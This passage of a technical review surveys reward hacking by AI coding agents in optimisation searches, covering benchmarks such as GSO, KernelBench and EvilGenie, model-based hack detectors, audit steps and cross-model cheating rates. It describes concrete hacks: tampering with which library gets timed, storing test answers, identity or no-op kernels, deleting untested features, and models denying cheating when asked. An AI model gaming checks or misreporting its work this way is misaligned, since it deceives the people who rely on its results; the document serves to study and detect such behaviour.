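Their evaluator credits a speed-up only if it passes a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the running times of both programs together and calculates how likely such a separation would be if the two were equally fast. The threshold is 10%, and a program that fails the test gets a speed-up of 1. This threshold is lenient but defensible for grading one final answer. In a search with 320 candidates no faster than the baseline, about 32 would pass by chance, so a search needs a stricter threshold or a second round of timing.

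Timings of very short tasks are especially noisy. In KernelBench's original ReLU task, the kernel ran for 0.013 ms, so a timing error of 0.005 ms would change the result by 38%. Scaling Intelligence Lab enlarged the task until it took 6.97 ms, so the same error would change the result by less than 0.1%.

Repeated timing is slow, however. At CUDA-L1's 30 minutes per candidate, a search with 320 trials would need 160 hours of GPU time. A search can save most of this time by timing every candidate briefly and repeating the full procedure only for those that might be the best.

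### Cost models when timing is too noisy

Another option is to count something that does not vary between runs, such as the instructions a program executes. Budanaz and colleagues note that one benchmark scores programs this way. In quantum compilation tasks, the evaluator usually counts gates or SWAPs, since the target machine may be unavailable or may not exist yet. A count has no random error, so the evaluator can detect an improvement of 0.1% from a single run.

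But a count only approximates running time, and the search will exploit the difference. A program can execute fewer instructions and still be slower, for example if it replaces simple arithmetic with lookups in a table too large for the cache. The count also has to come from the evaluator's own tools, for the same reason as in the Vulcan case. Where the real machine is available, a practical compromise is to use the count during the search and then time the best few candidates with the full routine. If the two rankings disagree, the one based on measured time should be used.

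## Gaming by outputs that pass every validity check

Even when every output passes the validity check and the evaluator measures speed accurately, a search can return a program that its user does not want. The program may be fast only on the benchmark's own instances or may have lost a feature that no test covers. Most of these cases are specification gaming, so sandboxes and better timers do not prevent them. They are also harder to judge than clock tampering, because some are fair solutions to a badly written task.

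### Hacks in real codebases

GSO is a benchmark in which coding agents speed up real software, such as the Python libraries NumPy and pandas. Each of its 102 tasks comes from an optimisation that a human expert made. The agent gets the code from before that change, along with a sample script to make faster. Its patch succeeds if it passes the correctness tests and reaches at least 95% of the expert's speed-up on hidden tests.

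Shetty and Jain (2025), in *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them*, found that many patches passed the correctness tests by gaming the benchmark. Their HackDetector, released in November 2025, judges a patch in three steps:

1. It assembles a file with the tests, the expert's patch, the model's patch and a short rubric that separates real improvements from gaming.
2. GPT-5 reads the file several times independently, and each time returns a verdict with its reasons.
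3. The majority verdict decides, and the share of verdicts that agree with it serves as a measure of confidence.

Shetty and Jain tuned the rubric by checking hundreds of flagged patches by hand. They then ran the detector on every attempt by a group of recent models. On average, it flagged 30% of a model's attempts as hacks. Some of these failed the correctness tests, but hacks that passed still made up 18% of attempts, and up to 30% for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3.

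Most of the hacks were too slow to count as successes. At the 95% threshold, the hack rate fell to 1–5% of attempts. That still changed the leaderboard, because models solved few tasks. With hacks removed, o3 dropped from second place to sixth, Kimi-K2 from fifth to tenth, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from ninth to thirteenth.

Newer results from Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PerfAgent*, show how much the problem varies between models. They ran two models on GSO with their own PerfAgent, which tells the model where a program spends its time. For comparison, they evaluated patches that GSO provides from the same models with a standard agent, OpenHands. Their detector combines GSO's with a check for code that behaves differently when a timing loop calls it. Converted from percentages to tasks, the results are:

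| Model and agent | Tasks solved | Judged to be hacks | Left after removing hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, OpenHands | 21 | 1 | 20 |
| GPT-5.1, PerfAgent | 45 | 5 | 40 |
| Kimi-K2, OpenHands | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2, PerfAgent | 11 | 5 | 6 |

A hack rate of 6% of attempts sounds low, but it was more than half of Kimi-K2's successes with OpenHands.

The detector's counts also include some metric tampering. In one task, o3 added a file that Python runs automatically at startup. The file hid the copy of NumPy that o3 was supposed to improve, loaded another copy installed on the machine, and added a faster function to it. The benchmark then timed the wrong copy. A stricter evaluator could prevent this by checking which copy it is timing, but the cases below need other remedies.

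### Fitting the benchmark's instances

A program can score well by relying on a feature that the test instances share but real inputs lack. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* compared scores on public tasks, which the agents could use, with scores on hidden ones. The public score improved without a matching gain on the hidden tasks in 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench, a benchmark of algorithmic problems. The paper calls this reward hacking, but a search can overfit in this way without breaking any rule.

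One GSO patch relied on the tests using only certain kinds of list. The task was to speed up a Hugging Face library that selects rows of a dataset by number. If the row numbers are consecutive, the library can copy the rows as one block, which is about 100 times faster than collecting them one by one. The human expert's version checks every number in the list, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's version checks only the first, middle and last. Given the list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4, it finds 0, 2 and 4 in the right places, so it returns rows 0 to 4, with row 3 instead of row 7.

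This failure is silent, and random tests would almost never find it. If 1,000 row numbers are drawn at random from 10,000, the chance that the middle and last numbers match those of a consecutive list starting from the first is about one in 100 million. A test using a consecutive list with two entries swapped, other than the first, middle and last, would expose the fault immediately.

One GPT-5 patch is less clearly a hack. It sped up NumPy's exponential function for half-precision numbers, which have 16 bits and so only 65,536 possible values, by calculating all the results in advance and storing them in a table. Shetty and Jain count this as a hack because the patch replaces NumPy's public function with a Python wrapper that helps only this number format and loses some of the function's other normal behaviour. The expert instead added proper half-precision code inside NumPy. But the table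 covers every possible half-precision input, so it would be a reasonable optimisation if it were inside NumPy's own function. In their work on the EvilGenie benchmark, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld found a language-model judge highly effective in unambiguous cases, but this case is ambiguous.

Storing results between runs can also be either a hack or a real improvement. Deng and colleagues ran a simple version of their agent on 100 tasks from SWE-fficiency, a benchmark similar to GSO. The agent's only feedback was the running time, averaged over many repetitions of the same work. It solved 62 tasks, but the detector flagged 18 of the solutions as hacks, 14 of which kept results or other data from earlier repetitions. When they reran the agent and timed only the first repetition, it solved 49 tasks, with 3 hacks. The number of genuine solutions changed little, from 44 to 46.

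Storing results would help users who often repeat the same library call, but SWE-fficiency repeated calls only to make the timing more reliable.

#### One stored circuit per target

The record in Crichigno and Flammia's synthesis challenge is a program that stores a finished circuit for each target. Its eight-qubit circuits use 23 CNOT gates instead of the standard construction's 46, and 25 instead of 73 for the harder target.

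The contract required a program that handles any instance, but there were so few targets that the agent could satisfy the rule literally by storing a circuit for each one. Storing the circuits also made the 30-second limit per instance ineffective in practice, since the agent could search for as long as it liked before submitting.

It is hard to call this cheating. The circuits are correct and usable, and an exhaustive search showed that those for up to four qubits use the fewest possible CNOTs. The submission is a fair solution to a task that was too narrow to test a general method. Crichigno and Flammia describe the results as individual constructions rather than a general algorithm.

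### Removing features

Deleting part of what a function does is often the quickest way to speed it up. Another GSO task concerned Pydantic, a Python library for checking data. When a program created a certain kind of data model, Pydantic searched the whole chain of active function calls to find where the request came from. It used this information to register the model so that Python could later save objects of that type to a file. The developer sped this up by looking up the one relevant call directly. Gemini deleted the registration, which made creating models much faster but caused an error when a program tried to save one of these objects.

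The patch passed because the tests did not try to save an object, but it still broke a rule in the benchmark's prompt. The prompt, reproduced in Epoch AI's *GSO*, requires the model to keep the code functionally equivalent and not to over-optimise for the inputs in the sample script.

Running the library's existing tests can catch some deletions of this kind, since they often cover features unrelated to the optimisation. PerfAgent runs only the tests that use the changed code, which cuts the number of tests on GSO by 66–99%. Adding this step to the simple agent raised the share of patches that passed GSO's correctness tests from 91.2% to 96.1%. However, it can't catch the deletion of a feature that has no test.

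### Delegating the work to an existing library

A model asked to write a new GPU kernel can instead call an existing library function that does the same computation. This is gaming only because the task was to write the kernel; in ordinary software work, calling the library is often the best choice. Comparing outputs does not catch this because the library's output is correct.

Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5 to write kernels in Triton, a programming language for GPUs. They found six kinds of hack. Their first defence reads the program without running it. It starts at the entry point, follows every function name it finds, and gives a reward of 0 unless it reaches at least one GPU kernel. From the way this check works, it should stop only some of the six:

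| Hack | What the program does | Stopped by the check? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls the library and contains no kernel of its own | Yes |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a kernel but never calls it | Yes, unless it also calls another kernel |
| Identity kernel | Calls the library, then copies the answer with its own kernel | No |
| No-op kernel | Uses its own kernels only to add zeros or multiply by ones | No |
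| Unused output | Runs its own kernel and discards the result | No |
| Ghost optimisation | Has a new kernel behind a condition that always chooses the library | No |

The last four include a call to a kernel, so checking them requires understanding what the kernel contributes. Tehrani and colleagues use a second copy of GPT-5 for this, with a prompt that describes the known hacks and lets it report unknown ones.

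The reward formula shows why a model would learn to delegate if nothing stopped it. A wrong kernel gets 0, and a correct one gets

reward = 1 / (1 + e^(0.8 − s))

where s is its speed relative to code from PyTorch's own compiler. Before training, GPT-5 solved 43.7% of the test problems on its first attempt, and its correct kernels ran on average at 0.73 times the compiler's speed. A kernel at that speed earns 0.48, so an honest attempt would earn roughly 0.21 on average once failures are included. A program that calls the library and matches the compiler's speed would earn 0.55 every time.

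Training a model to write Triton code can make it delegate work to PyTorch more often. *TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined two earlier models trained to write Triton, KernelLLM and AutoTriton, with ten attempts at each of 100 KernelBench tasks. Both models wrote code that looked like Triton but left the main operation to PyTorch or returned fixed values, and they did this more often than their general-purpose base models.

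Woo and colleagues use two layers of checks to train their own model. A rule-based program confirms that the code contains a Triton kernel, calls it, and does not rely on PyTorch's ready-made modules. A language model then compares the code with the task to catch cases such as a kernel that only copies data while PyTorch multiplies the matrices. If either layer rejects the code, the rewards for correctness and speed are both 0. The trained model delegated work to PyTorch far less often, but Woo and colleagues measured this with their own verification system, so the results would miss any trick that the system cannot recognise.

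*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, makes it difficult for the agent to delegate to an existing solution. It deletes the functions that the agent has to write, including their versions for other types of processor, and most tasks run without access to the public internet. The evaluator also confirms that the library calls the function being timed. Where existing code can be removed like this, the evaluator does not have to decide which library calls are acceptable.

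### Costs that the score leaves out

A search can also improve its score by worsening something the score ignores. The record schedules in Crichigno and Flammia's layout challenge use far fewer SWAPs than the swap network but are deeper on every grid from 4 × 4 upwards.

The difference comes from how each method chooses SWAPs. On 64 qubits, the swap network exchanges 31 or 32 pairs at once, so its 2,016 SWAPs fit into 64 rounds. The agents' programs choose SWAPs one at a time, according to how much closer each brings the qubits that still have to interact. The score does not favour SWAPs that can happen simultaneously.

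A deeper circuit gives the qubits more time to lose their state, while each extra SWAP adds a risk of error, so the better schedule depends on the machine. The agents did not cheat, because the contract's objective was the SWAP count and the evaluator reported depth beside it. The challenge would be badly written only for a user who also needs a shallow circuit. That user could set a maximum depth and minimise SWAPs within it.

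### A cost with too low a price

Including a cost in the score may not be enough. In *Evolving Quantum Error-Correcting Encodings for Molecular Simulation*, Heitritter, Brown and Hardikar (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design fermion-to-qubit encodings that also correct errors. An encoding's distance is the smallest number of single-qubit changes that can turn one encoded state into another. An encoding with distance 5 can correct any two errors, and one with distance 7 can correct any three.

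Each encoding comes from a graph. A vertex with v edges uses v/2 qubits, rounded up, so adding edges can increase the protection but also the number of qubits. The candidate is a program that builds the graph for a given molecule.

The evaluator scanned each program for forbidden operations, calculated the distance itself with an exact method, and kept its scoring code hidden from the model. Heitritter and colleagues also held two molecules out of the search. They say that these measures prevent metric tampering but cannot prevent specification gaming, which occurred in the first stage of their search.

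In that stage, called the climb, a program earned 40 points for correcting every one-qubit error, 80 more for every two-qubit error, 160 more for every three-qubit error, and so on, with partial credit in between. It lost 200 points for each tenfold increase in qubits, or about 60 for each doubling, and there were other, smaller penalties. Ignoring those smaller penalties, a program that doubled its qubits to correct every three-qubit error gained about 100 points overall, and one that used six times as many qubits would still have gained slightly.

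The winning program connected every vertex to every other one. It did achieve a distance of 7, but it used 98 qubits for each of the three training molecules, even the smallest, which needs only 8 without error correction. The search also kept producing graphs with fewer qubits, which scored lower because they did not reach the same distance.

The program found the best trade-off under the objective it was given, so the fault lies in the objective. KernelBench had similar faults, and Tehrani and colleagues removed problems that a program could solve by filling in a constant or skipping redundant operations. Heitritter and colleagues changed the objective instead. In a second stage, called compression, they required every encoding to have a distance of at least 5 and gave no credit for extra distance, so the score depended only on using fewer resources.

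This search started from an encoding program that used 272 qubits for the three molecules together and reduced the total to 168. The main idea was to delete a loop of edges that passes through every vertex once and contains only edges the molecule's interactions do not need. With 12 vertices, this leaves each vertex with 9 edges instead of 11, so it needs 5 qubits instead of 6, which saves 12 qubits per molecule. Part of the total saving came merely from removing waste in the starting program.

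The separate stages seem to have mattered. A comparison run with the same budget used a single score that first rewarded distance and then, once the program reached distance 5, rewarded lower resource use. It reached that distance within about a tenth of its budget but finished with about 291 qubits.

Error correction relies on repeated checks that each involve several qubits. Even the compression stage penalised large checks only lightly, deducting about 6 points for doubling the size of the largest check. The final encodings have checks on 11–16 qubits, compared with 4 in the surface code, a standard error-correcting code. Larger checks need extra equipment or operations, so the saving in qubits overstates the practical gain.

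A later search found an even leaner rule. It reached distance 5 on two unseen molecules but failed on methane, where Heitritter and colleagues could guarantee only distance 3. They therefore verify each new encoding and use the older rule if the leaner one fails.

### A compiler that omitted required methods

Kreppel and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 a detailed algorithm for its trapped-ion compilers, because in early tests it had not produced a working compiler without one. For a trap with junctions and side branches, the specification described three ways to clear ions that block the path to a gate:

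- Exchange places with the blocking ion.
- Push the blocking ion into a side branch.
- Park one of the gate's own ions elsewhere while the others move.

The compiler had to estimate how long each method would take and choose the fastest every time. A slow routine that always works was the last resort.

The first version passed all 14 acceptance tests on the first attempt but contained neither the three separate methods nor the cost comparison. It pushed blocking ions to nearby free places, tried four arrangements in a fixed order, and accepted the first that worked. If none did, it used the slow routine. Ten of the tests checked only that the schedule was valid, except for one that also had a time limit. The other four set limits on the schedule, but a compiler could meet these without the required methods.

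Claude Fable 5 received the same prompt and omitted the same part. This suggests the cause was not a quirk of one model, although both models come from Anthropic. The omission carried over into the next compiler, which was meant for traps of any shape. Its prompt listed some of the missing features as ones to keep, but Opus 4.7 left them out again. That compiler also passed its tests, but it cannot find a schedule for some traps with loops because the slow routine no longer works in every case.

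The tests missed another requirement, that the same input should always give the same schedule. Opus 4.7's compiler for the branched trap added decimal numbers in an order that could change between runs, so rounding differences sometimes changed a close decision. In the evaluation, this changed the first version's schedule for only one circuit, which had 50 qubits. The acceptance tests had included circuits of that type only up to 25 qubits.

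The model did not follow its written instructions, but there is little sign that it gamed a score. Leaving out the methods made the program simpler but not faster. Further rounds of optimisation restored the parking method and added a search for good starting positions. After these rounds, the handwritten compiler needed a median of 1.18 times as many time steps as the generated one on the main set of circuits. The generated compiler was slower on one family of circuits, typically by about 50%. Nobody knows whether the other missing methods would have helped.

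The substitution may be acceptable to a user who wants only short, valid schedules, but the program is incomplete if the user needs the specified algorithm, perhaps because later compilers will build on it. In that case, the tests should include schedule-length limits that only the required method can meet.

### Whether unclear instructions excuse the model

Whether a result counts as reward hacking depends on what the score was meant to measure, and the instructions do not always make that clear. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, argues that some supposed cheating comes from a reasonable reading of an ambiguous task. In one experiment, Hoang told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the prompt that the test measured "your ability to play chess". A chess engine was available on the machine, and Astra used it in all 20 games without mentioning it in its final answers. When Hoang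 replaced "your ability" with "your own reasoning", Astra used the engine in only one of ten games.

Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools can plausibly count them as part of its ability. A test should therefore distinguish breaking a stated rule from failing to guess an unstated one. The experiment covers one model and one task, and Hoang tried 41 prompts before choosing five for further testing. The drop is still too large to be chance, and it came from a fresh set of games. Ambiguity about the word "ability" does not explain why Astra left the engine out of its final answers.

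Brendan Long, replying to Hoang, objects that finding the right wording afterwards is little help. People can only use an AI system safely if they know before they ask that it will do what they mean. Someone writing an evaluator is in a better position because they can repeat a failed search with clearer instructions, but only if somebody notices the failure.

Clearer instructions do not always prevent reward hacking either. *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results* describes a small experiment in which o3 had to speed up model training. A language-model judge found reward hacking in all ten runs, and clarifying the instructions did not help. An instruction that said more about the situation reduced the number to three in ten. Gemini's Pydantic patch also broke a rule that was stated in GSO's prompt.

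How to fix the problem depends on whether the model misunderstood the task or ignored it. If clearer wording changes what the model does, the author can rewrite the task; otherwise, the evaluator has to enforce the rule. The distinction does not matter when deciding whether to use a program. The Pydantic patch is unusable and the stored circuits are correct either way.

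## Auditing a winning program before accepting it

Winning a search is itself a reason to check a program with extra care before using it. A candidate's score is its real quality plus an error, so a search that picks the highest of many scores tends to pick one with a large positive error. Timing noise usually inflates the winner's speed-up only slightly, but a flaw in the evaluator can inflate it far more.

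Suppose 1,000 candidates pass the validity check. Of these, 990 are honest, and their speed-ups follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The other ten exploit an unnoticed flaw, and their reported speed-ups are spread evenly from 1 to 5.

| Reported speed-up | Honest candidates expected | Flawed candidates expected | Share that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 990 | 10 | 1% |
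| Above 1.2 | 157 | 9.5 | 6% |
| Above 1.4 | 22.5 | 9 | 29% |
| Above 1.6 | 1.3 | 8.5 | 86% |
| Above 1.8 | 0.03 | 8 | 99.6% |

The winner is almost certainly flawed, even though almost all candidates are valid. Taking the runner-up instead would not help, because about eight flawed candidates rank above every valid one. If an audit finds an exploit, fixing the evaluator and rescoring the whole database is safer.

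### The steps of an audit

The cheap automatic steps come first, so that people spend their time only on what remains.

1. Rerun the winner in a clean environment. Build it from source on a fresh machine, with a new copy of the evaluator and new random seeds, and use only the new measurements. This exposes edited evaluator files, saved answers and lucky timings. It does not expose a trick that works every time, such as CUDA-L1's use of extra streams.
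2. Run it on held-out workloads that played no part in the search. They expose stored answers, as well as shortcuts that depend on some feature of the visible tests, provided the new workloads lack that feature.
3. Compare it with a strong baseline, meaning the best program that a user could already have. This might be a standard library with its usual fast settings, or a simple method that someone has tuned. The comparison exposes gains that come from a wasteful reference, but it gives no information about correctness.
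4. Inspect the code. Compare the winner with its seed, and undo the changes one at a time to see which of them produced the gain. This is often practical, since winners tend to be only a few edits from their seed. Pelleriti and colleagues found that edits that added an external library were among the likeliest to raise the score, so new libraries are a good place to start, although their labels were least reliable for this kind of edit. Inspection can reveal a deleted feature that no test covers, but it can easily miss a small numerical error.
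5. Have a language model judge the code. A model can read hundreds of programs and explain its suspicions, but it misses subtle hacks and flags some honest programs.
6. Have a person review everything that the earlier steps flagged, including any speed beyond the hardware limit. A person can decide whether users would accept a particular shortcut. If the earlier steps flag nothing, though, the person never sees the program.

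When a search returns a single short program, a person should read it regardless of the judge's verdict. Filtering is useful when there are hundreds of winning programs, or when the program is too long to read.

### A fairer baseline and hidden tests

*KernelBench-Verified*, published in July 2026, applied several of these steps to GPU kernels from seven models. Each model wrote five kernels per task without feedback, and only the fastest correct one counted, so even this small experiment selected for speed.

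Under KernelBench's usual rules, the kernels of the best model, GPT-5.5, were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch. The stricter evaluation let PyTorch use the faster but less precise TF32 arithmetic. It also tested each kernel on the original inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. A kernel that failed any of these four tests did not count. GPT-5.5's average then fell to 0.88 times PyTorch's speed, and the other six models did worse.

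The two changes mattered on different tasks:

| GPT-5.5's average speed-up | Usual rules | After one change | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 1.37 | 1.17 (hidden tests) | 0.90 |
| Chains of operations | 1.67 | 0.88 (TF32 baseline) | 0.85 |

Chains often contain a large matrix multiplication, which TF32 speeds up. Simple operations gain little from TF32 but are easier to fake. For ReLU, GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned the input unchanged if it had exactly the size used in the benchmark, and ran a proper kernel for any other size. Returning the input unchanged is correct when every number is positive, and the kernel scored a speed-up of 374 times. It would have passed tests with new sizes, but it failed on negative numbers at the original size. Most of the kernels that failed the hidden tests were caught by negating the inputs.

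The drop to 0.88 does not prove that GPT-5.5 writes slow kernels. The new baseline was introduced after the models had written their code, so kernels that kept full 32-bit precision were timed against a less precise reference. In a separate test with 16-bit numbers, where PyTorch already uses the fast hardware, GPT-5.5's kernels for chains of operations were 1.63 times as fast as the baseline. The original speed-ups were still a poor guide for users, who can turn on TF32 with one line of code. *KernelBench-Verified* did not use PyTorch's own compiler, which can merge operations automatically and would be an even stronger baseline.

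After both changes, 453 kernels still beat PyTorch. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, independently checked each kernel's source code for shortcuts that depended on the test inputs. Both flagged the same six. A manual review found that two of these were legitimate because they only fixed the length of a loop to suit the input size, a common practice in CUDA. That left four hacks, or 0.9% of the 453. Requiring both models to agree reduces false alarms but misses any hack that only one of them recognises.

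The audit also measured memory use, which KernelBench does not check. Of GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28% used more peak memory than PyTorch, which could make them unusable on a GPU whose memory is already nearly full.

### When the visible score rises and the real task does not improve

A kernel can be correct and fast in isolation and still not help the program that uses it. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measured how often this happens. Agents optimised 43 KernelBench tasks and 10 ALE-Bench problems for 100 steps each. On KernelBench, the agent saw the speed-up of the kernel alone, while the real task was to train a complete neural network containing that kernel. On ALE-Bench, the agent saw its results on some test instances, while the real score came from the full hidden set. An optimisation counted as reward hacking if it improved the visible score but not the real one.

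Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, reprint the full paper, which gives these rates for the plain search:

| Model | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

The paper's overall rates, 73.8% and 46.8%, also include four configurations in which the agent reviewed its own search for signs of hacking. In three of them, the agent had a 10%, 15% or 20% chance of doing a review after each step. In the fourth, it did a review after every new best score.

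Self-review was not a reliable remedy. On KernelBench, reviewing with 15% probability lowered the rate from 78.5% to 61.5%, and reviewing every new best program lowered it to 59.1%. But probabilities of 10% and 20% did not help, and there is no obvious reason why 15% should work when they don't. On ALE-Bench, reviewing every new best program raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

Longer searches made the visible score more misleading. On KernelBench, the share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. An auditor should also run the real task on some earlier versions of the winning program, since one of them may be just as useful and less specialised.

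These rates are a good estimate of how often a visible gain fails to carry over, but they overstate how often the agents cheated. If a kernel takes only a small part of training time, making it faster may have no measurable effect. The rule counts such a speedup as hacking whenever noise puts the measured result at or below the baseline.

Search does not always make agents more prone to reward hacking. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) made the same kind of comparison on agents produced by repeatedly rewriting the software around the model. Later agents hacked less on kernel tasks, even though such tasks were not used to select them. The experiment did not identify which rewrites were responsible.

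#### Tests that combine features

Zhao and colleagues later extended the comparison to 30 larger programming tasks, such as writing a database or an operating system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine those features. A database might pass separate tests for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, then fail a query that does all three. One common design passed every visible database test but only 35% of the held-out ones.

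Deliberate exploits were rare, but in one run, where the task was to write a C compiler, the search selected an exploit over a real compiler. One agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program and printed the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The real compiler, which the same agent had written earlier in the run, passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones.

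Held-out tests can also reveal an overlooked requirement. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote another C compiler under human supervision. The compiler passed a standard collection of more than 900 test programs, but that collection checks only that valid programs work. It passed 97.8% of Zhao and colleagues' visible tests and 83.3% of their held-out tests. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two.

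### Why held-out tests added little in EvilGenie

In EvilGenie (November 2025), Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems with editable test files, and held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. The held-out tests barely improved on what a language-model judge found by reading the solutions.

Three agents produced 435 solutions to the 145 problems with clear instructions. Nine of these (a count converted from percentages) passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Four of the nine were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case, three were heuristics that did not solve the whole problem, and two were clear hacks. Three other heuristics passed every test, as did a solution from an agent that had modified the test file.

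The difference comes mainly from the choice of held-out tests. EvilGenie drew its held-out tests from the same collection as the visible ones, so they could catch a program that had memorised particular answers but not one that relied on a feature common to the whole collection. *KernelBench-Verified* instead changed the inputs, and Zhao and colleagues changed how the program was used.

The amount of selection also matters. Each EvilGenie agent had ten minutes to write one solution, and only five of the 435 solutions were clear hacks, which left little for any detector to find. In a long search with a graded score, a program can accumulate many small gains that apply only to the visible instances. Pelleriti and colleagues ran the winners of such searches on the private tests of programming contests, and two of the four search systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems.

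### How far to trust a model judge

EvilGenie's good result for judges rests on a limited human review. People reviewed 27 solutions that some method had flagged or that looked like heuristics, and only spot-checked the rest. This measures false alarms well, but it probably would not have revealed a hack that every method missed.

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, avoided this problem by planting the hacks. Their dataset, TRACE, released in January 2026, contains 517 records of a coding agent at work, 249 of which contain no hack. A model generated the records, and software engineers checked them. The hacks fall into 54 categories, including editing tests and raising a time limit instead of making the program faster.

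The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it saw one record at a time and 63% when it could compare several. These are macro F1 scores, which count false alarms as well as missed hacks and give equal weight to recognising hacks and recognising honest work. Deshpande and colleagues call them detection rates, but they are not the share of hacks that the judge found. Random guessing would score about 50% on an evenly divided set, so 45% on single records is very poor.

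TRACE was meant to be hard. Its instructions asked for hacks that emerge gradually and are not obvious, and an average record has about 26 messages. EvilGenie's judge read one short program alongside its problem, where a list of stored answers is easy to spot. TRACE's judges also had more trouble with hacks that depend on the meaning of the code than with those visible in its form, and an optimised program that omits a feature is closer to the harder kind. Newer models may well do better than GPT-5.2, but an auditor should test a judge on known hacks before relying on it.

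Judges do better when they can compare records, and this is easy to arrange in an audit because the search database already contains the seed, the winner's ancestors and other correct programs to read alongside the winner. In TRACE, judges did better when more of the records in a group were free of reward hacking.

The audit should use a judge that neither the search nor the training has already used. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalising whatever a monitor detects can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor does not notice. A judge that worked well at the start of training may then miss most of the hacks that remain at the end.

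Even an unreliable judge can save a person a lot of reading. Suppose 453 kernels include five hacks, and the judge flags 80% of hacks and 5% of honest kernels. It would flag four hacks and about 22 honest kernels, so the person would read about 26 kernels instead of 453 and miss one hack. If the judge flagged only 40% of hacks, the person would miss three, and would probably not find them by checking a small random sample of the unflagged kernels.

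### How often the newest models cheat

The most recent comparison across models is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026. It gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which they cheated. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, summarises the results for models from several developers:

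| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be due to chance, but those between neighbouring models may be due to chance. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

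In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found higher rates than the best of these, using somewhat older models and a different kind of task. Agents had to find a hidden string by breaking into a simulated computer system, and cheating included searching the internet for the answer or attacking systems outside the task. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8% (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). Most of the five models tested would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Reading the models' written reasoning did not reveal every case either, so an auditor cannot rely on the generator's own account of how it got its result.

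Such rates depend heavily on the task. In EvilGenie, Codex with GPT-5 stored test answers on one of the 145 clear problems, but on four of nine problems whose tests were ambiguous or contradicted the instructions. In a further version of Hoang's chess experiment, where a file defined "your own ability", GPT-6 Astra used the engine in none of five games. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld caution that a falling rate on a fixed benchmark may only mean that cheating has moved to harder tasks.

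None of these rates comes from a long search for faster code, where they could be higher or lower. But even the lowest rate would still justify an audit. If a model cheats in 0.8% of independent attempts, a search with 320 attempts has a 92% chance of containing at least one cheat (1 − 0.992³²⁰). Many cheats will fail the validity check or gain nothing, but one that passes with a large false speed-up is likely to be the winner.
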